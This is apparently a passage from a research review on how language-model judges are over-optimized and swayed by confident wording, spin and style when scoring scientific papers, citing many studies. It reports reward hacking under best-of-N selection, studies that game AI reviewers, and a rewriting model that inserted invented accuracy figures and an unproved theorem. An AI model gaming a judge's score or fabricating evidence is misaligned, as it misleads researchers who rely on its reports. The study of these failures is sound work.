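Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on people's choices, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such algorithms to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As they let the models move further from their starting point, the quality of the summaries rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results. When the limits on this movement were loose, the models did best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the algorithms. But GPT-4 decided which summaries were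 better, so these results reflect a language-model judge's opinion, not the accuracy of the summaries.

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. studied ensembles of reward models. According to Zhou, ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it. Combining scores can cancel errors that differ between the models, but not errors they share.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give the law that Gao and colleagues couldn't find for how gains depend on the amount of training data. They prove that, for normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows at most like √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly ln M, optimizing harder can't raise this limit. For best-of-N selection, K is about ln N − 1, so the number of candidates worth scoring grows at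 most in proportion to M. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold score closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy.

All the quality measures so far are the opinions of models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used questions with known answers instead. They let four reward models choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and compared the winner's accuracy with that of a random answer:

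| Reward model (parameters) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +21.7% |

The figures are relative changes in accuracy. On arithmetic, selection made the answers worse only with the smallest reward model, for which accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew. The other three reward models still improved accuracy with thousands of candidates. They may have improved it more at some smaller N, but these results are much better than we would expect if accuracy generally declined at large N.

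### Theory that doesn't depend on how the score arose

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far best-of-N selection can fall short of a good alternative system. Leaving out constants, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

C × ln(1/ε)/N + ε × √N

C is large if the generator rarely produces the good answers that the alternative system gives, and ε is the score's typical error on the generator's ordinary outputs. As N grows, the first term shrinks because good answers are more likely to appear, while the second grows because answers with badly wrong scores are also more likely to appear. Those badly scored answers can be too rare to affect ε much.

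The best N grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the error raises it by a factor of about 1.6. This formula comes from a worst-case guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with √N, but many real scores will do better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) repeats the analysis using how often the chosen answer beats a rival instead of average quality. The result is more favorable to best-of-N selection, but the bound also has a term for reward hacking that grows with N.

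Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as N grows, the winner's average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They call the theorem "inevitability of reward hacking", but a rise followed by a fall is only one of the four patterns it allows. Quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how true quality changes with the score among the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring candidates. Average quality rises and then falls only if true quality increases with the score among the lowest-scoring candidates and decreases with it among the highest.

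Suppose that a candidate's chance of being correct is u(1.5 − u), where u is the fraction of candidates that score lower. The worst-scoring candidates are never correct, those three quarters of the way up are correct 56% of the time, and those at the very top 50%. A random candidate is correct 42% of the time. Best-of-N selection raises this to 53% with four candidates and to a peak of 54% with five or six, after which it declines to 52% with 16 and 50% with 1,000. Adding more candidates brings the rate closer to the 50% of the very top scorers, which is still better than a random pick. Gao's best-of-N formula instead eventually predicts an unlimited loss, which is impossible for a percentage of correct results.

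Neither proof depends on whether the score comes from a trained reward model or from a language model with written instructions. Both therefore apply to an AI reviewer that ranks independent drafts from one generator, as long as the reviewer's instructions stay the same. The second proof also requires that the reviewer never gives two drafts the same score.

The second result also gives a reason to check how average validity changes near the top of a judge's scores. In the simple normal model of a judge's score, average validity changes with the score along a straight line, so selection either helps throughout or does harm from the second candidate on. For validity to rise and then fall as candidates are added, the line must bend down near the top. This could happen if a judge reserved its highest marks for papers that claim a breakthrough, because few such claims are true, while its middling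 marks still separated competent work from poor work.

### A preference is not a fact

Gao and colleagues observed a fall in the score from another model, the gold model, and that score can differ widely from correctness. In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, and the gold score dropped to −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer.

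Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people really want. In research, that mismatch is the central problem. A convincing but wrong paper could score well with both the proxy and the gold model, so correctness could fall while both scores rise. A paper with correct results can also lose approval because it is badly written.

Studies that check correctness give mixed evidence. They include the arithmetic results of Huang and colleagues and Zhou's experiment, in which a prompted model trained on its own verdicts. In Zhou's experiment, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between score and truth widened, as it did for Gao and colleagues, but accuracy did not rise at first and then fall.

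### A judge without training labels

A prompted judge has no training set of labelled research results, so there is no M to put into the law of Aouad and colleagues. It also has no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar candidates. The underlying language model has been trained on many papers and usually on some human preferences, but not to tell true findings from false ones. The judge can make errors on ordinary papers as well as unusual ones, for example when the text leaves out the decisive fact.

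The prediction that a larger proxy is safer is weaker for judges of research. Gao's larger proxies learned the gold model's labels better, but a larger judge given the same PDF still has no access to the runs that the authors left out. It may well catch more reasoning errors. In Zhou's experiment, a 14-billion-parameter judge started with a lower false-positive rate than the 4-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers, but training against the smaller judge also raised the larger judge's rate, from 57% to 77%.

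The generators have also changed. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. Their finding that a stronger generator doesn't overoptimize more is therefore one of the least safe to apply to research selected by a language-model judge.

### Errors that anyone can read

A proxy's preference for the tornado would have been hard to predict. A judge's likely weaknesses are easier to name, because they often follow features of prose such as confidence or polish. But reward models can also be swayed by such features. Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models relied more on length, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a test in which trained reward models still gave high scores to fluent reasoning with corrupted steps.

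Readable errors are easier to exploit. Confident overstatement is common in scientific writing, so selection may find it among as few as two drafts. A generator can also be steered toward it. An instruction to stress the importance of the findings changes every draft before selection, and N doesn't measure that change. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that selecting answers by a score that never penalizes higher reported confidence can make the reported confidence less reliable, even if the score contains no noise.

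KL is a poor safety limit for research systems. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL. The best-of-N formula can also overstate the optimization pressure. If a judge accepts 46% of candidates and the system picks at random among those, KL can't exceed ln(1/0.46), or 0.78, however many candidates there are, but the formula gives 1.84 for 16 candidates.

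### A proxy that can change

Developers can rewrite a judge's prompt in minutes, which might reduce overoptimization against a fixed proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing the proxy in reinforcement learning. If developers divide the optimization into k equal stages and train a new proxy for each, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with one proxy throughout. They assume that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances covered in the stages add up.

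The benefit comes from fresh human judgments of the answers the system now produces. A new prompt doesn't add that information unless someone has checked some of the winners and found what the judge missed. Telling a judge to ignore confident wording may correct that error, but the next round of selection will favour whatever the new instructions don't cover.

### Few candidates, many rounds

A research system may produce only 16 papers to select from, far fewer than the 60,000 answers a chatbot can produce to one question. Selecting the best of 16 gives d = 1.35, less than half the distance that Gao and colleagues explored. With a good judge, the system might never reach the distance at which true quality peaks.

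Repeated selection can produce a larger KL divergence than a single selection among many drafts. Suppose a system writes four revisions of a paper, keeps the one with the highest score and revises that one again, for ten rounds. Each round adds up to 0.64 to the KL divergence between this loop and one that chooses revisions at random. The total can reach 6.4, which is more than for the best of 1,000 independent drafts, although the judge has read only 40 texts. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such a loop, because each round starts from a different text, so correctness could switch between rising and falling more than once.

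The best N is also harder to find when few candidates have a known true quality. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding it, but the method needs a sample of candidates with both their scores and their true quality. Gao and colleagues could measure true quality, as they defined it, by running a model, which isn't possible for most research results. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a score such as Co-Scientist's Elo rating guide the search only as long as it predicts later correctness, and keeping the evidence for the final verdict out of the search.

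Even a simple test for a drop in correctness near the top of the ranking would need a large sample. In the example where correctness falls from 56% three quarters of the way up the ranking to 50% at the top, the test would need about 1,000 candidates of known correctness from each of those two places to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

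## Which features of a paper raise its score when the science is unchanged?

The loss from selecting research by a judge's score depends on which features of the text raise the score, and by how much. Better-written papers often contain better research, so to isolate the effect of the writing, several groups have rewritten papers while trying to keep the science fixed, then compared the scores of the versions.

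Expressed confidence is distinct from *polish*, which is the quality of the English, and from *impressive claims*, which are stronger statements about the same results. An example of an impressive claim is calling a treatment "at least as effective" as the alternative when a trial found no significant difference.

### One paper in four styles

In the most careful of these experiments, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers in four styles. The papers were submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas.

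Two of the styles differed in polish. One imitated a native English speaker and used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences. The other imitated an experienced researcher who writes English as an additional language. Both had to be grammatical and fit for publication, so this part of the experiment compared two kinds of competent prose.

The other two styles differed in how confident they sounded, and so in their use of hedges such as "likely" and boosters such as "certainly". The team illustrated this with a sentence from its own introduction that called a task "challenging". In the hedged version, the task "appears challenging", and in the confident version it "poses a clear methodological challenge".

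The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, and the hedged versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. The hedged versions were much further from ordinary scientific prose than the confident versions, because they had about nine times as many hedges as the originals.

The rewriting instructions prohibited changes to facts, numbers, citations, technical terms and the scope of claims. The team checked the rewrites by comparing passages from each version with the original using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity was at least 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. AlignScore, a model that estimates whether two texts agree on the facts, gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the hedged ones. The score for the hedged versions rose to 0.935 when the team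 deleted hedges and boosters before comparing, so these words accounted for part of the disagreement. About 80% of the sentences in the confident versions and 72% in the hedged ones were identical to the originals.

All these checks are automatic, and they can miss small changes in what a sentence asserts. In one of the team's examples, a rewrite that "should preserve" the scientific content became one that "preserves" it, so a requirement became a statement of fact. In another, papers written in different styles "invariably differ" in quality in the confident version and "tend also to differ" in the hedged one. A single counterexample would refute only the confident version. The experiment therefore holds the data and methods fixed, but some claims change slightly.

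Six AI reviewers then read the versions one at a time. They scored each version from 1 to 4 on soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, and from 1 to 10 overall. An overall score above 4.5 counted as an acceptance.

### Confident wording matters more than polish

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions:

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
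|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The two versions tied for the remaining papers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tone decided the outcome for nearly a quarter of the papers. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed their decisions, but only because their average marks, about 7 and 8, are far above the threshold.

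Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference and the noisiest scores. When it scored the same text repeatedly, the standard deviation was 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for four of the other reviewers. Many of its changed decisions are probably noise, since it also changed its decision on 11% of papers in each direction when only the polish differed.

Polishing the writing had almost no effect on the overall mark. The native-like version scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the other version, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the reviewers could tell the versions apart, so the rewriting is unlikely to have been too subtle to matter. When the team instructed them to give substantial weight to style, they favoured the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other for GPT-5.5, 4.3 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 times for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

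The team also combined the two features in 126 of the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident, non-native-like version higher for 24% of them and the hedged, native-like version higher for 4%.

Native-like wording raised the clarity mark from four of the six reviewers and left the other marks largely unchanged. Confident wording raised all six reviewers' marks for soundness, significance and evidence. Both versions of a paper report the same experiments, so a reviewer that marks the evidence higher in the confident version is treating tone as a sign of stronger experiments.

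The result held under three neutrally worded prompts. On 126 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher 7.4 to 9.0 times as often as it scored it lower. The preference occurred among both accepted and rejected papers, although it wasn't statistically significant for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the rejected ones.

Comparing the judge's scores with human reviewers' scores would not have revealed the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, yet its scores for the original papers were closer to the human reviewers' average than another human reviewer's scores were.

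The judge's average marks for the two tones differed by 0.41 points, slightly less than the standard deviation of its marks for a single text (0.49). But selection makes small differences more important. Suppose that a system writes up one experiment in both tones, that the confident tone adds 0.41 points, and that the judge gives fractional marks with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.49). A confident draft then gets the highest mark 72% of the time with one draft in each tone, and 84% of the time with eight in each.

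### Hedges cost more than boosters earn

A difference between the confident and hedged versions could mean that the confident ones gained or that the hedged ones lost. The reviewers' average marks for the original papers help to separate the two:

| AI reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
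| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them significantly lower.

The rewriting changed more than tone, though. It also removed references to the appendices, which no reviewer received. Some reviewers may have given the originals credit for material they couldn't see.

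Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and boosters separately, using a dictionary and simple rules, and had three of the reviewers score the edited papers. The percentages show how often the edit raised or lowered the score:

| Edit | Frequency per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding hedges to the confident version | hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 | 7% up, 23% down | 6% up, 39% down | 26% up, 40% down |
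| Removing boosters from the confident version | boosters from 3.2 to 1.4 | 14% up, 15% down | 14% up, 23% down | 28% up, 31% down |
| Adding boosters to the hedged version | boosters from 0.8 to 2.9 | 7% up, 21% down | 12% up, 23% down | 22% up, 37% down |

Adding hedges lowered scores from all three reviewers, while removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged text also lowered scores, perhaps because mixing tentative and emphatic language seems inconsistent. A writer who wants a higher score would therefore gain more from deleting hedges than from adding boosters such as "clearly".

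But the team added 6.3 hedges per 1,000 words and removed only 1.8 boosters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, decreases in score outnumbered increases by 33 percentage points when hedges were added and by 9 when boosters were removed, or about 5 points for each word changed per 1,000 in both cases. With GPT-5.5, adding hedges still had the larger effect per word, at 2.5 points compared with 0.6 for removing boosters. These per-word figures assume that the effect grows in proportion to the number of words changed, which may not be true.

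Inserting words by rule can also make sentences clumsy, and a reviewer may reasonably give clumsy prose a lower score. This objection applies less to the main comparison, because a language model wrote both versions in full.

Judges showed a similar pattern two years earlier on factual questions. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident" or "I'm not sure" to answers and gave each judge a reference answer for comparison. Llama-3-8B, a small model, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 90% when they expressed certainty and 48% when they expressed doubt. Expressing doubt also reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 53% to 13%.

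The larger Llama-3-70B varied much less, accepting 95%, 94% and 92% of the same correct answers. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct and ignored the added phrases.

### What a hedge can tell a reader

An expression of doubt shouldn't affect the verdict when a reference answer is available. But a reviewer of a new paper has no reference answer, and the authors know things that the text leaves out, such as how many variants they tried before one succeeded. Writing "may" instead of "shows" can reflect this knowledge, and a reviewer would then be right to take it into account.

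There is evidence that the tone of papers written by people helps predict whether their findings will replicate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, studied 299 preregistered attempts to replicate social science findings. The language of the original papers helped to predict which findings would replicate, even after the team accounted for many other characteristics of the studies and their authors. Papers whose findings replicated tended to be detailed, transparent and confident, while the others tended to be vague and show signs of persuasion techniques.

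A sensible reading habit can fail when a machine chooses the tone of a paper. Suppose that half of all claims in a field are true, and that authors hedge 30% of their true claims and 60% of their false ones. An unhedged claim is then true 64% of the time and a hedged one 33% of the time, so a reviewer is right to trust unhedged claims more.

Now suppose a system removes the hedges from every paper before review. Only half of the claims are true, as before, but a reviewer who judges unhedged claims the way they used to will overestimate each claim's chance of being true by 14 percentage points.

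The hedges added in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment were uninformative in the same way. The model added them regardless of how strong the results were, so the reviewers were wrong to mark the evidence down for them. This doesn't show that reviewers would be wrong to respond to an author's own hedges.

A hedge is also more informative when it includes a reason. A reviewer can check the reason in "The gain may be noise, because scores vary as much between runs", but "the method appears to improve accuracy" gives none. The experiment mostly tested hedges without reasons, because the instructions forbade the model to add new content. It therefore doesn't show whether AI reviewers also lower a paper's score when its authors name a specific weakness. If they do, selection by score would tend to remove the sentences that later readers most need.

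### Rewriting whole papers

A research system that revises its own papers would change much more than hedges. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested broader rewriting on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote each paper once in response to an AI review of the original. Across 24 conditions (four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers), scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

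The team attributes the increase in scores mainly to style. On average, the rewriting added 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", to each paper and removed 23. It also added 52 hedging words and removed 29. Scores rose even though the papers contained more hedges, which seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging.

The amounts of hedging were quite different, however. In a 7,000-word paper, 23 extra hedging words would be about 3 per 1,000, while the hedged versions by Macharla Vasu and colleagues had about 12 more per 1,000 than the originals. The list of hedging words also included "approximately" and "typically", which often make a statement more accurate. A few well-placed qualifications may help a paper, particularly if the first review included a complaint about excessive claims.

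More seriously, the rewriting didn't keep the science fixed. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But the rewriting also added a section of invented accuracy figures to one paper and a theorem without a proof to another. The 0.45-point figure therefore measures the effect of automated rewriting, including some fabrication, and not the effect of style alone.

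Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, set up a stricter test for this reason. They used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major conferences on language processing. Rejected papers made up about a third of the sample. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and then edited it in response, for ten rounds. In the strictest setting it could make only superficial edits, and a further call to the same model checked each one. The team also had the reviewer score the unedited papers repeatedly, to see how much the marks changed by chance:

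| Setting | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

The effect size d is the average change in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The 36% figure alone overstates the effect of superficial editing, because 27% of scores rose without any editing. Compared with that baseline, editing added 9 percentage points to the share of scores that rose and took 6 off the share that fell. The effect was larger for rejected papers (d = 0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13).

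Hatzel and colleagues adapted instructions from Baumann and colleagues, removing the parts that could lead to more than cosmetic changes, and found no significant effect at their threshold. Some of the original 0.45 points may therefore have come from added content. But the two studies also used different models, papers and editing methods, so it's unclear which of these differences explains why the results differed.

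Papers scored no higher when the model was allowed to fabricate evidence than when it could make only superficial edits. It seldom invented results and mostly added detail about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training held it back, or that the additions introduced inconsistencies that lowered the score in the next review.

Two studies designed to game AI reviewers, *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) and *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), also report higher scores with the scientific evidence unchanged.

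It's hard to have a language model polish a paper's prose without also changing its confidence and claims. In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs more polished and compelling for a leading journal. All 45 revisions made stronger claims than the originals, for example by adding superlatives or removing hedges. The paragraphs were synthetic, and the word "compelling" invites exaggeration, but a developer who wants only smoother prose could easily write such an instruction.

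### The same trial, described more favourably

The rewriting studies mostly tried not to change a paper's claims. Medical research offers a more direct test, because researchers often present disappointing clinical trial results favourably, which is called *spin*. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts that overstated the value of a cancer treatment when the trial had found no statistically significant benefit on any primary outcome. An earlier research team had edited each abstract by hand into a neutral version of almost the same length.

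In one trial, for example, the cancer took 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with treatment B, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). The spun abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" and that it offered patients an additional option, while the neutral abstract concluded that A was "not more effective".

The 22 language models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun abstracts. The difference was 0.71 points for clinicians and researchers who answered the same question in the earlier study. Even models that detected spin well when asked to look for it were more susceptible to it than these experts.

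This shift is much larger than those in the studies of AI reviewers, but it isn't directly comparable because the question was about the treatment rather than the paper's quality. Ratings of the study's rigour and importance, which are closer to what a reviewer scores, changed less. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Some pairs of abstracts also differ in the outcomes they report. In the example, the neutral abstract includes the number of deaths and the time until treatment failed, while the spun one omits both. Missing information, rather than favourable wording, may therefore explain part of the difference in ratings. In a further test on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o, the difference was 1.99 points.

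An AI reviewer that reads a full paper has more chance to notice exaggeration, because it can compare the abstract with the results. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a method for scoring how far the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction exceed the evidence in the rest of the paper, and reports that training makes models better at this. Researchers could use such a score to vary how much a paper claims while keeping its tone constant, which none of the rewriting experiments above did.

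Wording meant to persuade the judge can also raise the score of work that is wrong. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 older models as judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?* and found that such wording raised the scores of incorrect mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average.

Of the three features, expressed confidence has the strongest evidence, especially the penalty for heavy hedging, which all six AI reviewers applied in tests on 504 papers. Polish, meaning native-like English, hardly affects the overall score, though a badly written paper might well lose more. Impressive claims shifted ratings the most, but that evidence comes from medical abstracts rated on treatment benefit.

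### Does better writing deserve a better score?

Some of these increases could be fair, because a clear paper is easier to understand, check and build on. Human experts preferred APRES's revisions, which shows that automated rewriting can produce papers that people like better.

Baumann and colleagues accept that language models can improve readability and grammar, but they argue that rewriting adds no experiments and that widespread rewriting would make papers more alike. In their study, the average similarity between the introductions and abstracts of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Greater similarity may be a good reason not to reward rewriting, but it doesn't show that individual papers didn't improve.

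The separate marks from Macharla Vasu and colleagues provide a better test of whether reviewers favoured the confident versions because they were better written. If so, the clarity mark should have risen too. It did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so clearer writing may explain part of their preference. But Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no significant difference in clarity and still gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, which good writing can't justify. Reviewers can also reward presentation without raising their marks for the science, as they did with native-like English.

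Hatzel and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether human reviewers would also prefer the papers whose scores rose after superficial edits. Having people review the edited papers would help. But even if the reviewers did prefer them, this would show only that people and models share a preference, since confident prose can sway people too.

How much presentation should count also depends on what the score is for. A conference chooses papers for its members to read, so clarity is a reasonable criterion. A research system can also reasonably keep the clearest of several write-ups of one experiment, provided they all make the same claims.

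But the score is misleading when the system chooses between different experiments. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a confidently written result would on average outrank a heavily hedged one whose science deserved up to 0.4 points more.

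## Why do judges accept results that are wrong?

A judge's preference for confident wording does less harm if the same judge also penalizes bad science heavily. If a judge scored flawed studies two points below sound ones, a 0.4-point bonus for tone would seldom change the winner. To estimate the harm, we therefore need to compare the effect of tone on the score with the effect of validity.

### Telling sound proposals from unsound ones

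In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for machine-learning research proposals. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness. They counted a paper as sound if its average soundness mark was at least 3 on a four-point scale and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped the papers in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

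Twelve models read each hypothesis and plan, wrote a justification, and rated the proposal high or low. The standard prompt described both ratings neutrally. A strict prompt told the models to answer "low" unless the proposal was clearly rigorous. The table gives the share of proposals that a model approved, and how many times likelier it was to approve a sound proposal than an unsound one:

| Model | Standard: sound | Standard: unsound | Ratio | Strict: sound | Strict: unsound | Ratio |
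|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 76.1% | 60.7% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.5% | 1.0 | 25.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 1.3 | 35.9% | 10.9% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.4 | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% | 62.8% | 1.5 | 18.8% | 5.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Average of all twelve | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |

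With the standard prompt, a model's approval is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. Of all the proposals, 58% are sound, compared with 63% of those that a model with the average approval rates would accept. For GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models with this prompt, the share is 75%.

A simple length rule does about as well as the average model. Ho and colleagues approved every proposal longer than a cut-off, set halfway between the average lengths of the sound and unsound proposals. This rule approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 1.5. Using the labels to set the cut-off gave the rule an advantage, but applying it doesn't require reading the proposals.

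Ho and colleagues conclude that the strict prompt replaces one kind of error with another. That's a fair objection if every good idea deserves a chance, but a research system that can test only ten of its thousand ideas can lose many good ones, and the strict prompt often works better for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected four fifths of the sound proposals, but 82% of the proposals it approved were sound. However, strictness isn't dependable. GPT-5.4 rejected everything, which leaves nothing to select, and the open model Kimi-Linear approved slightly more of the unsound proposals (49.7%) than of the sound ones (47.0%).

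### What the labels can show

ICLR's reviewers saw complete papers, so a low mark for soundness may reflect results that the proposal doesn't contain. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound. Among the same 327, they approved 65.3% of those that were unsound according to the original reviewers' marks. The reviewers' access to the full papers therefore doesn't explain the models' leniency.

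Neither label measures correctness, however, because design alone doesn't determine whether a study's conclusion is true. Even a well-designed study can reach a false conclusion by chance. Only one expert judged each proposal, so we also don't know how often two experts would agree, or how well people would do at the models' task. Leaving out the middling papers probably made the task easier than real screening.

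### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

The models do respond to a proposal's content. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model evidently detects gross mismatches, and the flaws it misses are subtler.

The training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable doesn't seem to explain why judges accept wrong results. Qwen3.5-35B approved 81.0% of the unsound proposals before this training and 80.8% after it. Within the same model family, approval of unsound proposals rose with size, from 69.0% at 2 billion parameters to 80.8% at 35 billion.

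Ho and colleagues also suggest, from a few written justifications, that models may give too little weight to weaknesses they have already identified. One proposal promised to save computation with a speech-processing method that trains on both sound and video but needs only one of them in use. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan included no measure of speed or memory and called the omission important, but still rated the proposal high, crediting its well-known datasets, suitable baselines and range of tasks. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) saw something similar with complete papers in *BadScientist*, where AI reviewers often gave fabricated work acceptance-level scores, sometimes after voicing concerns about its integrity.

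Older open models rarely gave low scores. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine of these models score full papers out of 10. The models' scores were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by about a point or less on papers rated 7 or higher.

Equal generosity to all papers wouldn't affect selection, but a narrow range of marks is more damaging. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models on three groups of ICLR papers that human reviewers had given average marks of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. When the models read only the text, their average marks for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2. The gap between clear rejections and clear acceptances was therefore at most 0.2 points, half the effect that tone alone had on Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks. That comparison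 is between different models, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows human marks much more closely.

### Faulty logic inserted into papers

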